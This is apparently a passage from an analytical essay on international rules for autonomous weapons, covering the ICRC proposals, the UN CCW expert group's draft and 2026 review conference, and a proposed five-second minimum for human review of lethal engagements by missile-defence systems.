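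The ICRC's proposed rules, first set out in 2021, would restrict a gun that fires only at missiles but would not prohibit it. They would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use the weapon. They would also require that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

A warship in open water can accept most of these limits. The limit on situations is harder to accept, because the ICRC suggested using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. Applied strictly, this would forbid automatic fire over a town, where a rocket defence may protect more civilians than anywhere else. A ship beneath an air route would also have difficulty complying. The suggestion makes more sense as a reason to limit automatic fire to small areas and short periods when civilians are nearby.

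### The UN draft and defensive weapons

Governments have discussed such limits in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Netherlands worked on the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or if it is used only to damage or destroy objects. Phalanx in its automatic mode therefore counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, although it normally destroys missiles. The draft leaves open, however, the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

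On the last scheduled day of talks in September 2026, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. This choice makes sense because the same gun can shoot at a missile or a fishing boat, and a government could call almost any weapon defensive. But it also means that governments with missile defences have to consider those defences whenever they negotiate about autonomous weapons.

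The chair also distinguished approval of a group from autonomy. A particular formation is a specific group of targets if the people carrying out the attack have identified it themselves. If they give the system a category and the system determines which objects belong to it, the system is autonomous. An officer who approves fire on the 20 tracks of one raid would seem to be approving a specific group, while one who authorises fire at anything low and fast is using the system autonomously.

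The December draft would ban a weapon it covers only if the weapon cannot comply with the law of war, or if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. For the other weapons it covers, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which governments should ensure by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. It also calls for a defined perimeter, use against military objects only, and a way to deactivate the system in time.

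Turkey stated for the record in September that it understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation", and not to require constant direct human control. It also opposed using the text as a step towards a binding treaty. Self-protection on these terms is close to what an Aegis or Phalanx crew does when it sets conditions in advance.

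The experts formally adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, as the chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Reaching consensus meant weakening the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

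For air defence, the loss of predictability and reliability may matter most, because a crew that lets a weapon fire by itself needs to know how it will treat an aircraft with a broken transponder. Another paragraph, which in the December draft told governments not to manufacture or transfer weapons that could not be used lawfully, was removed a day earlier. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, the chair explains that it was dropped because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted this but were willing to continue with the text.

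### What the review conference decided

The convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. It did not give a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

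Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed to the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block the plan.

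Other counts of support differ because they measure different things. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the convention and had a say in its decisions. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations. A vote for such a resolution commits a government to less than a vote for talks it would have to join.

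China's position is harder to place on this scale. Reuters did not name it among the opponents. In papers of 2018 and 2022, China supported a ban on autonomous weapons that have a narrow set of features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Such a ban would not cover a missile defence with an operator and an off switch, or many of the weapons that the treaty's supporters want to restrict.

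The December draft does not require any of these governments to give up missile defence, so a dispute about Phalanx probably does not explain the deadlock. The harder questions are whether any limits should be binding and how far they should apply to weapons that attack. Governments that dislike strict rules can use missile defence to argue against them, because requiring human approval for every shot is least reasonable there.

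### The five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a more precise rule, a minimum of five seconds for a person to consider a lethal engagement. This number lies between the three-second and seven-second results from the driving research described earlier. Five seconds is a reasonable guess at how long a person needs to look at a screen, but the driving research did not test decisions to fire, so it does not show how long a person needs to judge a target.

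If decisions take ten seconds on average with a standard deviation of four, as in the earlier examples, only about 11% of officers would be ready to decide within five seconds. The rule would let the others take longer, but an officer under pressure may treat the minimum as the expected time.

The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems. The exemption is necessary for some attacks, because an anti-tank rocket or a low mortar bomb can leave less than five seconds to respond. In the saturation example, spending five seconds on each of 20 tracks would take 100 seconds, but the crew has only 60.

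The rule would not have changed the mistaken shootdowns whose timing is known. The shortest reported decision time, ten seconds for Flight 752 according to the Revolutionary Guards, is twice the minimum. The shootdowns were also air-defence engagements, which the exemption might have covered. The minimum would not have helped much in Gaza either, where a reviewer reported spending 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked.

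A five-second minimum review time would slow people who approve recommendations almost as fast as they appear. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each of 100 targets would need a little over eight minutes instead of a little over three. That delay is minor for a planned operation, and software can enforce and record it. But the rule can't ensure that the reviewer uses the extra three seconds to check the target. If the minimum applies to each approval rather than each target, a commander can also meet it by approving 36 targets together in five seconds.

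The waiver also weakens the rule, because commanders could use it to set the rule aside for other systems, and those most anxious for speed have the most reason to do so. Requiring a written explanation that someone outside the unit reads afterwards would make a waiver less tempting without slowing an urgent attack.

The exemption for defensive systems could also be narrowed to attacks that leave too little time for a pause, instead of covering a whole type of weapon. A ship's combat system already estimates when a track will arrive, so it could hold each shot for five seconds when there is a minute to spare and only a few tracks, and skip the pause when time is short or many tracks are waiting. Against the single subsonic missile in the earlier example, the crew would still have 68 of its 73 seconds. The rule would then apply to slow drones that arrive one at a time, which are often the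 tracks most easily confused with light aircraft.

### Whether the limits can hold

The American exemption, the UN draft and the Red Cross position all depend on some combination of supervision and limits on targets, place and duration. The limit on targets is only as reliable as the weapon's ability to recognise them, as the Tornado case shows.

A limit on place is easier to check, because pilots and controllers can see a boundary on a map. The limit becomes weaker as weapons reach farther. A circle with a radius of 100 km has about 11 times the area of one with a radius of 30 km, and more aircraft will cross it by accident. The American directive sets no maximum distance for local defence, but it requires regional commanders to get specific approval before they use an exempt weapon outside the terms of the exemption, for example to fire at people beyond the fence. The directive applies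 only within the Department of Defense, so it does not automatically bind personnel from another agency who borrow a weapon, as border officers borrowed the laser at Fort Bliss.

Supervision is the condition most likely to be met formally but not in practice. The directive requires only that the design let operators step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. It does not set how many weapons one operator may watch or how quickly that person must be able to act. With six and a half seconds to veto a Phalanx shot, about one officer in five would decide in time. A supervisor is more likely to prevent a second mistaken shot than the first, but the first would already cause unacceptable damage if it hit an airliner.

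The directive has a similar gap on duration. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, but an engagement takes seconds, while the weapon may stay in automatic mode for weeks. A time limit on automatic mode, like the one described earlier, would close this gap.

The UN draft's limit on the number of engagements is less familiar and may be more useful. Suppose a weapon may fire at four tracks before it needs a person's permission to continue. If a software fault makes 20 returning jets look like missiles, the force loses at most four of them before someone has to approve more shots. In a real raid, the cap slows the rate of fire. A ship that launches one interceptor every five seconds can fire 12 in a minute, but only ten if the operator takes five seconds to renew permission after every four. A cap of one would not have saved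 the first jet near Gettysburg, but it would have protected the second, because the officer who said nothing for almost five minutes after the warning would have had to give permission before the cruiser could fire again.
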